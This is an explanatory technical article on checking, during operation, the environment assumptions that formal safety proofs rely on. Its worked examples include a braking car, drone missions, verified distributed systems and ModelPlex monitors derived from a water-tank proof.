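# Runtime checking of environment assumptions behind formal guarantees

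## What a formal guarantee assumes about its environment

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has some property, called its formal guarantee. For example, the guarantee might be that a compression program always restores the original file, or that a robot never drives into a wall. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case the theorem describes. For long proofs, a program called a proof checker confirms each step. Researchers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and robot controllers in this way.

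A formal guarantee rests on a proof about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and the world may differ from that description. An environment assumption is a condition on the world outside the verified component that the proof takes for granted, such as that the road is dry, that the network delivers each message once, or that the processor behaves as its manual specifies. If the condition fails, the theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to the running machine. In runtime checking of environment assumptions, a program called a monitor checks these conditions while the system operates. When it detects a violation, a person or another part of the system can react, often by passing control to a simpler controller.

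### A braking car

A car drives along a straight road towards an obstacle. Every T = 0.1 seconds, its controller measures the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v, and then either holds the speed or brakes as hard as it can.

A car braking at a constant deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 6 m/s², that is 33.3 m. This value of b is slightly cautious for a dry road, since UN Regulation 13-H requires a mean of 6.43 m/s² in its dry braking test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H and UN R78 comparison*. The controller holds the car's speed only if d is greater than vT + v²/2b, and otherwise brakes. At 20 m/s the threshold is 35.3 m, which is the braking distance plus the 2 m the car covers before the controller can decide again.

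To prove that this car never hits the obstacle, suppose a cycle begins with d greater than the braking distance, v²/2b. If the controller holds the speed, the car travels vT, and the rule ensures that more than v²/2b remains. If the controller brakes for a time t, the car travels vt − bt²/2 and slows to v − bt. Its braking distance is then (v − bt)²/2b, which equals v²/2b − (vt − bt²/2). The braking distance has shrunk by exactly the distance travelled, so d still exceeds it. The condition that d exceeds the braking distance is therefore an invariant, meaning that once it is true, it stays true after every cycle. Because a braking distance is never negative, d stays above zero.

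The algebra is sound, but its conclusion depends on facts about the road, the sensors, the computer and the obstacle. The table sorts these facts by kind. The last column gives the result for a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at the last moment the rule allows.

| Kind | Assumption in the proof | One way it can be false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | A slippery road allows only 3 m/s² | The car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |
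| Sensing | The distance and speed readings are correct | The distance reading is 5 m too long | The car hits the obstacle at almost 8 m/s |
| Timing | The controller decides every 0.1 s and the brakes act at once | The computer stalls for 0.5 s | The car hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s |
| Other agents | The obstacle is stationary | The obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 6 m/s |

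There is also an assumption about the start: the car must begin with more than its braking distance in hand.

A stronger proof can relax an assumption by requiring more of the robot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a proof for a robot whose obstacles may move at any speed up to a limit V. The robot takes v/b seconds to brake, and the obstacle can come V·v/b closer in that time, so the robot has to keep that much extra distance, which is 5 m for the pedestrian in the table. The proof still assumes that no obstacle exceeds V, and a cyclist may exceed a limit chosen for pedestrians.

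### From the model to the road

Engineers specify this kind of conditional guarantee as an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs a statement A about the environment with a statement G about the component. A component meets the contract if G holds whenever the environment satisfies A (A ⇒ G). Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain that this lets a team develop and verify a component without full knowledge of where it will run. However, nobody can establish whether A holds until the component has an environment. In the car's contract, G is "d is always above zero" and A is everything in the table's second column, together with the starting distance.

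A contract of this sort can still live entirely inside the mathematics, with A as one more formula about a model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the step out of the model explicit. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which is a property of a model m and the offline material x behind it (training data, calibration logs), from an operational guarantee G, which is a property of a real system w in its actual environment e. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, u = (w, e, m, x). The relation between them is

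(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the property, and if the assumptions are true of this particular pairing of model and world, then the deployed system has the property too. Proof supplies the first premise only. In the car's case m is a point that slows at a constant rate, while w has tyres, brake fluid and a radar that may be dirty.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be a statement that could turn out to be true or false, so "the environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify. Their own example of an assumption that qualifies is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data its designers used to train and calibrate it.

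### What researchers write down

The same three researchers surveyed the assumptions in published work on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery). They reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (safeguards that act during operation). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, tried to write each assumption in formal notation, and tagged each assumption and guarantee by subject, sometimes with several tags.

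Modelling assumptions, which describe how the researchers simplified the system and how well the simplification fits, made up 53.8% of the assumption tags. Constraints on the outside world, such as the behaviour of other agents, made up 19.0%. Physical assumptions, which in the survey include timing and starting states, made up 18.7%, and sensing and perception together made up the remaining 8.5%.

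That last figure is troubling because safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags, and a controller can only avoid what its sensors detect. Perception assumptions had a smaller share among safety guarantees than among guarantees about performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues cite an exception, a controller whose safety proof assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. Engineers can test that condition, and a monitor can check it by counting missing measurements.

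Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, although such networks are common in perception and control. The few that appeared mostly concerned training, such as a bound on how much the network's output may change when its input changes slightly. Most papers treated the network as another smooth function in the model. When a guarantee based on such a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible, because nobody specified what the network had to do.

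Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their survey. Manual tagging is subjective, and their broad "abstraction" tag may have absorbed statements that were really about sensors. Their search terms favoured papers on modelling and verification. Page limits also lead authors to leave things out, so a gap in a paper doesn't necessarily mean a gap in a deployed vehicle. The figures are good evidence of what researchers write down, but much weaker evidence of what engineers check. Still, a monitor's designer has to start from a written assumption, and often none exists for sensing and perception.

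### Silent mission failure

An implication A ⇒ G is true whenever A is false, whether or not G holds. The car that slides into the obstacle on a slippery road therefore satisfies its contract, because A is false on such a road. The proof contains no mistake, and an engineer who checks the contract against the crash log will find no breach.

Contract-based methods for finding faults follow the same logic. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a component's contract evaluates to FAIL only when its assumptions hold and its guarantees do not. This rule is sensible for finding the part to repair, since a component that received bad inputs may be working correctly, but the rule does not protect a car's passengers when an assumption fails.

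*Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, 2022) describes how drones following automatically generated plans can fail their missions without anyone noticing. The planning software cannot handle continuous space, so it divides the terrain into discrete zones and produces a plan that provably achieves a discrete goal under discrete assumptions. For the real mission to succeed, the discrete assumptions must also hold in the real world, and reaching the discrete goal must amount to reaching the real one. In the paper's terms, a silent mission failure occurs when both the real goal and the real assumptions fail. The implication from assumptions to goal is still satisfied because the assumptions are false, and the user cannot tell this outcome from success.

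Gorostiaga and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue flight. The plan sends a drone to photograph each zone and then counts that zone as searched, which assumes that the picture covers the whole zone. But a camera may need several seconds to take a high-resolution image, and if the drone tilts or drifts during that time, the picture misses part of the ground. The plan can then finish with every zone counted as searched, even though a missing person may be lying in a strip that no picture shows. Their monitor checks the drone's position, height and tilt at every instant between the command to the camera and its response, with a tilt limit of 0.0523 radians, or three degrees. If a check fails, the monitor logs the data so that the operator can see afterwards which pictures to distrust.

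### Where verified systems have failed

Assumptions fail in practice often enough to matter, and the best-known evidence comes from software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several servers cooperate to keep data consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the team found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

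Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The team found none in the distributed protocols, although it looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Such protocols are known to be hard to implement, and users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four comparable unverified systems within a year.

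The shim-layer bugs reflect false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a network connection returns a client's entire request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. They also assumed that entries in the log on disk are always complete, so a crash in the middle of a write could leave a server unable to restart. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may lose or duplicate packets, but the proof assumed a reliable network. A duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data. In another case, the verified code itself ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because nobody had reasoned about memory.

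Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues may have missed faults outside the source code and specifications they concentrated on. Later cases show much the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes tests of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in the proof language Lean. Over 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the verified code. But a crafted 156-byte file overflowed a buffer in Lean's runtime, the unverified layer that every Lean program runs on, and a second flaw crashed the library's archive parser, which had no proofs.

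The evidence from cryptography is more mixed. Bhargavan, who develops verified cryptographic libraries, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified stubs and wrappers. Bhargavan reported in February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of the library libcrux. By June, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) had listed thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, consistent with Bhargavan's experience. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in the verified specifications and proofs. No monitor of the environment will detect those four, because a proof of the wrong statement is wrong in any environment.

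The environment can be another program. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) discusses a project in which AI agents prove that open-source libraries never crash, using each library's existing test program as the specification. The paper illustrates this with a small constructed library whose test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof that this never crashes is correct, but it assumes a caller that reads only once. A program that reads twice, 40 bytes at a time from a 64-byte stream, makes the library read 16 bytes past the end of the data.

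Developers can find many such errors before release. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Other assumptions must be checked while the system is running, because they can be true at one time and false at another. A network may run for weeks without duplicating a packet and then duplicate one, and a road that was dry at noon may freeze by evening.

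### Checking one run

Runtime verification is the study of how to check a running system against a specification by observing it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) sets out the basic terms. A trace is the sequence of events in one execution. For the car, an event could be one control cycle, with its distance, speed and brake command. A monitor reads the trace as it grows and after each event gives one of three verdicts: holds, violated, or not yet known. The third verdict is unavoidable because the monitor has only the beginning of the trace and often detects only part of what happens.

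For the assumption that the obstacle stays still until the car has stopped, the runtime monitor's verdict is "not yet known" while the car is moving and the obstacle has stayed still. The verdict becomes "violated" permanently if the obstacle moves before the car stops, and "holds" if the car stops first. For the assumption that full braking always delivers 6 m/s², a single weaker braking makes the verdict "violated", but the verdict can never become "holds" because the next braking may be on ice.

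Model checking, a common automatic method of proof, asks whether a property is true of every possible execution of a model. A monitor's verdict covers one execution, the one that is happening, and leaves all the others open. In return the monitor can work without a model, on measurements from the actual road. Sokolsky and colleagues combine the two methods. Engineers verify A ⇒ G before deployment and monitor A afterwards, which turns the specification into

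(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

On the slippery road, the first half is still true but useless, and the second half requires an alarm. The alarm helps only if it comes early enough. A monitor that measures deceleration gets no evidence about the road until the controller brakes. By then the obstacle may be 33.3 m away, and at 3 m/s² the car needs 66.7 m to stop.

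## Building a monitor from a written assumption

An engineer turns a written assumption into a monitor by expressing it as a formula, choosing the signals needed to evaluate it, generating code from it, and deciding where that code runs and what an alarm should trigger. For example, the braking car's assumption that full braking delivers 6 m/s² becomes a formula requiring the speed to fall by at least 0.6 m/s in every 0.1-second control cycle in which the brakes are fully on. Evaluating this formula requires two signals, the brake command and the measured speed.

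Sensor noise complicates even this simple case. If each speed reading may be off by 0.1 m/s, the measured change over one cycle may be off by 0.2 m/s, and a car that brakes at exactly 6 m/s² may appear to brake at anything from 4 to 8 m/s². Measuring over five cycles narrows the range to 5.6 to 6.4 m/s², but the alarm then comes half a second after braking begins, when a car that started at 20 m/s has already travelled more than 9 m.

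### Formulas for a drone mission

Some assumptions behind the drone missions described earlier were written as formulas from the start. In *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues call these explicit assumptions because they appear in the planner's discrete model. One is that the drone will report arriving in a zone only after a command to fly there. The monitor for it stores the destination of the latest command and raises an alarm if the drone reports arriving anywhere else.

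Implicit assumptions connect the discrete model to the physical world, so they are not in the model. One is that a photograph covers its whole zone. No sensor on the drone measures coverage, so the monitor instead checks a stricter condition on position, height and tilt. The drone must stay within 1 m of its target point, above 8 m, and within the three-degree tilt limit. At the planned height of 8.5 m, a three-degree tilt moves the centre of a downward-facing camera's picture by about 45 cm, in a zone 4 m wide. Because the condition is stricter than necessary, the monitor may flag a picture that did cover its zone.

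Another assumption is that the drone stays out of no-fly zones. If the drone enters one, the monitor reports the violation and calculates how far inside the drone is.

Gorostiaga and colleagues write these monitors in HLola, a version of the monitoring language Lola. In Lola every signal is a stream, a sequence with one value per time step, and engineers define new streams by equations over existing ones. For example, this equation smooths noisy position readings:

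yₙ = (xₙ + 1.2yₙ₋₁ − 0.3yₙ₋₂) / 1.9

Here x is the raw reading and y the smoothed one. Smoothing leaves a constant reading unchanged, and a single reading that is 1 m off moves the smoothed position by only 0.53 m at that step. Because the equations use values from a fixed number of past steps, engineers can calculate before take-off how much memory the monitor needs, however long the flight lasts. When the team analysed its real flights, the monitor's memory use stayed at about 13.4 MB.

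### A monitor inside the component

A monitor can check only what reaches it, so its position matters. Sokolsky and colleagues place the monitor in the component's input-handling code. Their example is a program that calculates distance travelled from a list of GPS points. Its contract assumes that each line holds one point, with a timestamp, a latitude between −90 and 90, and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that timestamps never decrease.

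The program reads this text through an input/output library, which may skip line breaks or discard part of a line before the program receives anything. The monitor therefore checks what the team calls an internal assumption, a condition on the values the library returns.

To build the monitor, a tool follows the program's control flow and replaces each library call with a transition labelled by the type of value it returns. This produces a small state machine that accepts a repeating sequence of one integer followed by two decimal numbers. An engineer then adds the ranges and the ordering of timestamps, mostly by hand. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a value breaks one of these constraints.

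Since the library can change the input, an alarm might in principle occur on input that meets the contract. A second proof, before deployment, rules this out. The team adds the library's effects to the state machine. If a library function skips line breaks, for instance, the extended machine accepts any number of them before each value. A checker then establishes that the extended machine M accepts every input that the contract's assumption A allows:

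L(A) ⊆ L(M)

where L stands for the set of accepted inputs. An alarm means that the input lies outside L(M). It must then lie outside L(A) too, so the violation is real. The proof doesn't work in the other direction: an input can violate A and still lie inside L(M), in which case the monitor stays silent.

Sokolsky and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of the program, one that reads number by number and one that reads line by line. The same monitor works for both. The table shows what happens when the input format changes.

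| Change in the input | Program that reads number by number | Program that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds an altitude to each point | Wrong values, very likely with a stream of alarms | Correct distance, because the program ignores the altitude |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct distance | Wrong distance and no alarm |

In the top left case, the program reads the altitude as the next timestamp and the real timestamp as a latitude. A timestamp in the thousands is far outside the range for latitudes, so the monitor soon raises an alarm. In the bottom right case, the library treats the whole file as one line, and the program takes only the first point from it. That point satisfies every constraint. A stronger contract that required the file to end with the number of points would let the monitor detect that some were missing.

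The monitor also detects only violations of the added constraints. The tool derives the state machine from the program, so the program always follows the machine's order of integers and decimals. The team also left out type conversions, such as a library function that reads an integer as a decimal. Comparing L(A) with L(M) would show which violations the monitor misses, but determining which of those do harm is harder. Engineers could put the monitor in the library instead, where it would receive the raw input, but they would need to know in detail how the library works.

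### What an alarm triggers

The simplest response to an alarm is to record it. For the search-and-rescue mission, the drone team flew a small commercial quadcopter over an area divided into 116 zones. An onboard computer logged the flight data, and the monitor later detected assumption violations in the logs.

A monitor can also intervene during the flight. The team tested this in a simulator with a fixed-wing aircraft that patrolled three locations. The planned path assumes a constant turning radius, which requires a constant speed over the ground, and wind changes both. The monitor uses a simplified model of the aircraft and its autopilot to simulate the rest of the route and predict how far from its target the aircraft will pass. It also adjusts the airspeed between 15 and 30 m/s to keep the ground speed near 21 m/s.

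In the test, the simulated wind grew steadily stronger. At about 100 seconds, near C, the speed adjustment was enough. On the aircraft's second trip from A to B, the predicted miss rose above 100 m, and the system recalculated the path until it found one that reached B. At about 240 seconds, near C again, the wind was too strong and the aircraft received an order to return to its launch point.

In a third mission, the monitor passed its predictions to the planner, which could then change the mission. If the monitor predicted that the aircraft would miss a location completely, the planner skipped that location. The monitor waited several time steps before passing on this prediction, to give the speed adjustment time to work. In a strong headwind, the aircraft skipped A and flew to B, and the planner ended the mission when the predicted path to C strayed too far.

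These few missions show that the monitors can run on small computers and that a prediction can arrive in time to be useful, but not how often the monitors miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

If the violated assumption concerns another component, the alarm can also guide repair. The method in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* traces the assumption back to the components whose guarantees should have made it true. It cannot determine whether the component that received the bad input has also failed. It also does not help with assumptions about the outside world, such as wind, because no component guarantees them.

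### Verdicts from a model

The flight monitor predicts trouble because it contains a model of the aircraft. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, turn this idea into a general method. Their monitor has a model K of the system and a property φ to check. After each observation it considers every run of K that is consistent with the observations so far, and gives one of four verdicts:

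- **Holds:** such runs exist, and φ is true of all of them.
- **Violated:** such runs exist, and φ is false of all of them.
- **Not yet known:** φ is true of some and false of others.
- **Out of model:** no run of K is consistent with the observations.

The monitor keeps two sets of states that the system could be in now, one from runs that make φ true and one from runs that make φ false. It updates both sets after each observation, so it doesn't have to store the whole trace. If only the first set is empty, the verdict is "violated"; if only the second is empty, it is "holds". If both are empty, the observations don't match any run of the model.

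A short example produces all four verdicts. Suppose an aircraft carries a single parachute, so K states that the parachute opens at most once. The property φ is that the parachute never opens. An operator can reset the monitor, which then evaluates φ from that moment on but still takes earlier events into account.

| Step | Observation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parachute closed | Not yet known | It may still open |
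| 2 | Parachute opens | Violated | φ is now false |
| 3 | No opening | Violated | Later events cannot make φ true |
| 4 | No opening, operator resets the monitor | Holds | K rules out a second opening |
| 5 | Parachute opens | Out of model | No run of K contains two openings |

Without the model, the verdict at step 4 would be "not yet known", and it could never become "holds", because the parachute could still open at any later step.

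A model can also let a monitor reach a verdict without observing the fault itself. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, gives the example of a water heater. In the model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to 100, and falls by 10 to 20 per step while it is off, down to 0. Only a fault switches the heater off, and faults are permanent. The property is that whenever someone switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. The monitor receives only the temperature and the switch command.

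Suppose someone switches the heater on and the readings are 0, 20 and 10. The drop means the heater is off, so there was a fault and the water will never reach 100 degrees. The monitor reports "violated" after three readings. Without the model, it could never report a violation, since the water might always heat up later. The model also allows an earlier verdict when there is a deadline of seven steps. If the water is below 40 degrees after four steps, it still needs to gain more than 60 degrees, but it can gain at most 60 in the remaining three steps. The monitor therefore reports the violation three steps before the deadline.

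Running time depends on the model. For models with finitely many states, the monitor for each tested property processed 500 traces of 50 steps in under a second. For the water heater, whose temperature is real-valued, the fastest algorithm needed 0.9 seconds on an eight-core laptop for the two example properties on the three-reading trace. That would be too slow for a car that decides every 0.1 seconds. The researchers suggest using the monitors on systems with infrequent observations, such as planetary explorers.

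### Checking an assumption and relying on one

A monitor checks an assumption if it can raise an alarm when the assumption is false. It relies on an assumption if its verdicts may be wrong when the assumption is false. The car's brake monitor checks that the road allows braking at 6 m/s², and it relies on the assumption that the speed sensor is accurate.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, by Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, describes a monitor that uses an assumption to make up for missing data. The monitor checks that a processor's last three load readings add up to at most 15. In the example, the first reading is missing, the next three are 4, 5 and 7, and the monitor assumes that any missing load is between 1 and 5. At the third step the total is therefore at most 5 + 4 + 5 = 14, so the verdict is "holds". If the missing load was really 7,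 the total was 16 and the verdict is wrong, but no later reading will reveal the mistake. At the fourth step the missing value has dropped out of the sum, which is now 4 + 5 + 7 = 16, so the monitor correctly reports a violation whatever the first load was.

In assumption-based runtime verification, the monitor both relies on the model and checks it. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to events with exact or uncertain times. One of its example properties requires event *a* to occur within the first 10 time units and event *b* not to occur in the first 20. The model states that *b* never occurs within 10 units after an *a*. Suppose *a* occurs at times 5 and 15, with no *b* so far. The verdict at time 15 is already "holds", because the model rules out *b* until time 25.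 That verdict is wrong if *b* then occurs at time 18, but still correct if *b* occurs at time 22. In both cases the monitor changes its verdict to "out of model", so the operator learns that the model has failed but not whether the property has.

The "out of model" verdict also requires observations that contradict the model. Suppose somebody pours cold water into the tank and the temperature drops from 20 to 10 degrees while the heater is working. The model doesn't allow for added water, but the readings still fit the model, so the monitor wrongly reports a heater fault.

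To check only an environment assumption, an engineer can use that assumption as the model K and choose a property that is always true. As Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta point out, the monitor then has only two possible verdicts: "holds" and "out of model", which serves as the alarm.

### Errors in the monitor's own specification

A formula can be wrong even if a tool translates it into code perfectly. A simplified listing in Zudaire and colleagues' paper requires the drone's roll angle to be less than 0.0523 radians, with no absolute value. Read literally, it would accept a drone tilted 20 degrees to one side, because that roll angle is about −0.35 radians, which is less than 0.0523. The later listing in Gorostiaga and colleagues' paper includes the absolute value.

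*Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer) extends Lola so that engineers can prove properties of a monitor before using it. The engineer writes assumptions about the monitor's inputs and assertions about its outputs. A solver then tries to prove by induction that the assertions hold at every step if the assumptions do. If the proof fails, the solver produces a sequence of inputs as a possible counterexample.

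The main example is a monitor that can command an aircraft to brake on the runway, open a parachute, or abort a landing and climb. The assertion is that it never commands two of these at once. Braking cannot coincide with the others because it requires a height below 1 m, while climbing requires at least 10 m and the parachute more than 100 m. Above 100 m, however, the parachute and the climb could coincide. The proof rules this out by assuming that the parachute opens only if the aircraft has left its permitted area, and that the aircraft never attempts a landing outside that area.

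In a longer article with the same title, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues check ten monitor specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The specifications had passed tests with flight logs and simulations, and their authors considered them correct. The solver found errors in four of them, including a division by zero and a missing absolute value. It also found that a fifth, which rates two sensors, could classify both as trustworthy when they tied at 50%.

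One error was in a fuel monitor meant to warn the operator as the tank emptied. It calculated the fuel level as (starting fuel − current fuel) / starting fuel, which is the share already used, so a full tank counted as 0% and an almost empty one as nearly 100%. The solver exposed the mistake because an engineer had asserted that a low-fuel condition, once true, stays true. Another monitor was meant to detect a frozen sensor by checking whether six readings in a row were identical. At the start of a flight, it filled in missing earlier readings with zeros, so a first reading of exactly zero would have counted as a frozen sensor.

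The proof method is sound, so a specification that passes satisfies its assertions whenever its assumptions hold. It is also incomplete, meaning it rejects some correct specifications. The assumptions about the monitor's inputs can also fail during operation. Baumeister and colleagues therefore generate a further check that tests those assumptions at every step and tests the assertions only after an assumption has failed. Compared with testing both at every step, this reduced the processing time per event by up to 64% when no assumption failed, and increased it by up to 34% when the assumptions failed at every step.

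## Deriving a monitor from the safety proof

A hand-written monitor can contain mistakes or leave out an assumption that the proof uses. An engineer who already has a safety proof can instead use a theorem prover to derive the monitor from it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) introduced the method of the same name, which does this when a computer controls a physical process. A longer article, also titled *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), added full proofs and a procedure that needs no manual steps. The derived monitor is an arithmetic formula that compares consecutive measurements. As long as the formula is true at every control cycle, the safety proof covers what the real machine has done so far.

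### A water tank

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a tank that must never overflow. It contains x litres of water and can hold at most m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures x and chooses a flow f in litres per second. A positive f fills the tank, and a negative f drains it at no more than 1 litre per second. The flow then stays constant until the next decision.

Since the controller may have to wait ε seconds before it can choose again, an inflow of f can add up to fε litres. The rule for a safe choice is therefore

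−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

With m = 1 and ε = 2, a tank that contains 0.8 litres allows an inflow of at most 0.1 litres per second, which would fill it in exactly two seconds.

To prove that the rule works, Mitsch and Platzer describe the controller and the water in a single program. They use differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. One control cycle of the tank consists of four statements, which run in this order:

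- **f := ∗** gives f any value whatsoever.
- **?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)** discards the run unless that value obeys the rule. Together with the free choice of f, this represents every controller that follows the rule, whatever its other goals are.
- **t := 0** starts a clock.
- **{x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}** describes the plant, which is the physical system under control. The level changes at rate f and the clock at rate 1, for as long as the level is not negative and the clock shows at most ε.

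The full model, *tank*, repeats this cycle any number of times. In dL, [*tank*]P means that P is true after every run of the model, and ⟨*tank*⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The safety theorem is that if ε is positive and the level starts between 0 and m, then [*tank*](0 ≤ x ≤ m). Its proof uses the fact that no cycle lasts longer than ε, so the level never rises by more than the free space m − x.

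### Why checking the level is too late

A monitor that checks only the safety property, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, can detect a fault too late to prevent an overflow. Suppose the tank contains 0.9 litres and a faulty controller opens the inlet to 1 litre per second. The monitor raises no alarm because the level is still within its limits. The tank overflows a tenth of a second later, but the next reading may be two seconds away.

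Checking the invariant doesn't help here, because the tank's invariant is the same as its safety property, 0 ≤ x ≤ m. The invariant also doesn't specify how the level should change, so a leaking inlet could raise the level for many cycles without violating it. Some systems have an invariant that is stricter than the safety property. The braking car, for example, must stay further from the obstacle than its braking distance. But once the car is closer than that, it can no longer stop in time, and the proof shows that braking is safe only while the invariant holds, so a useful alarm has to come before the invariant fails.

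Platzer's lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* distinguish the parts of a safety theorem by what can still be done after an alarm. If the starting condition is false, the system can refuse to start. If a control decision breaks the rule, the monitor can replace it. The plant is harder to check because physics has no source code to inspect. A monitor can only compare the plant's behaviour with the model and, if they differ, trigger the best fallback available.

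### From the proof to a formula

The monitor needs to establish whether the model could have produced the latest readings. Let x be the previous level, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the new level, the flow since the last decision, and the time since then. The question in dL is whether this statement is true:

⟨*tank*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

In words, some run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one. A computer cannot easily evaluate this statement during operation, because it contains a loop, a free choice and a differential equation. ModelPlex therefore gives it to a theorem prover before deployment. The prover cannot prove it, since it is false for many possible readings, but the attempt removes the difficult parts one by one:

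1. The monitor will run in every cycle, so the prover replaces the loop with a single cycle.
2. The free choice and the test become "there is a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε".
3. The differential equation has the solution x + fT, so the plant becomes "there is a duration T after which the level is x + fT", with the limits on level and time holding throughout.
4. The readings supply the unknown values, f = f⁺ and T = t⁺.

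The conditions that the prover cannot prove in advance are the ones to check at runtime:

| Condition | Origin in the model | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε | The controller's rule | The controller commands 0.3 litres per second when the tank contains 0.8 litres |
| x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ | The motion of the water | A valve sticks, or rain falls into the tank |
| 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε | The clock | The computer stalls for three seconds |
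| x ≥ 0 and x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 | The level cannot be negative | A faulty sensor reports −0.2 litres |

The formula is short enough to write by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out two easy mistakes. Someone who sees t := 0 in the program might require t⁺ = 0, although the clock has been running since that assignment. They might also forget that the limit on the level applies at both the start and the end of the cycle. The prover's rules exclude such errors.

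The argument for the monitor's correctness combines the two kinds of dL statement. If a pair of readings satisfies the formula, some run of the model connects them. If every pair since the start satisfies it, these runs join into one run from the first reading to the latest. The safety theorem covers every run of the model, including this one, so the latest reading is safe.

If the ModelPlex monitor raises no alarm, the readings are proven to fit the model. An alarm may be harmless, though. For instance, a tank that fills more slowly than the model predicts violates the formula without any risk of overflowing. The GPS monitor in the previous section gave the opposite guarantee, since an alarm proved that the input had violated the contract but the absence of one proved nothing.

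### Three monitors

The complete formula includes the new water level, which is known only after the water has moved. That is too late to stop a bad command, so ModelPlex derives three monitors that run at different points in the control cycle.

The **model monitor** runs at the start of each cycle, before the controller, and uses the complete formula to compare the previous reading with the current one. If the formula is true, the change fits the model and the current state is safe. If it is false, the proof no longer applies and a simpler, verified fallback controller takes over, as in the Simplex architecture described in the next section. In the tank example, the fallback drains the water. The monitor raises an alarm only after a deviation, which may already have caused an overflow. Frequent alarms suggest that the model is wrong and needs revision.

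The **controller monitor** runs after the controller has chosen a command and before the command reaches the valves. It checks that the command satisfies −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε. ModelPlex obtains this shorter check by letting the plant run for zero seconds, which the model allows, so the differential equation disappears. If the command passes, the tank will stay safe until the next decision, provided the water behaves as the model predicts. If it fails, the fallback's command replaces it. The controller can therefore be any program, even an unverified one.

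The **prediction monitor** also runs before the command takes effect, but it allows for the plant deviating from the model by a limited amount. It checks every level the tank could reach within that limit before the next decision, including levels reached between readings. If all of them are safe, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the tank is still safe.

### The deviation bound

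To use the prediction monitor, an engineer has to supply a deviation bound, which is an assumed limit δ on how far the real plant can depart from the model. For the tank, suppose the level may change at any rate between f − δ and f + δ. The highest level it can reach before the next decision is then x + (f + δ)ε, so the monitor has to check that

x + (f + δ)ε ≤ m

Suppose m = 1 litre, ε = 2 seconds and δ = 0.05 litres per second. At 0.8 litres, the controller monitor accepts an inflow of 0.1 litres per second, but an unexpected extra 0.05 litres per second could raise the level to 1.1 litres. The prediction monitor accepts at most 0.05 litres per second at that level. When the tank is full, this monitor requires the controller to drain at least 0.05 litres per second, even if there is no extra inflow.

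Without a deviation bound, no command is safe. Even if the tank is empty and draining at its full rate, an unexpected inflow of 10 litres per second would fill it in about 0.11 seconds, before the controller gets its next reading.

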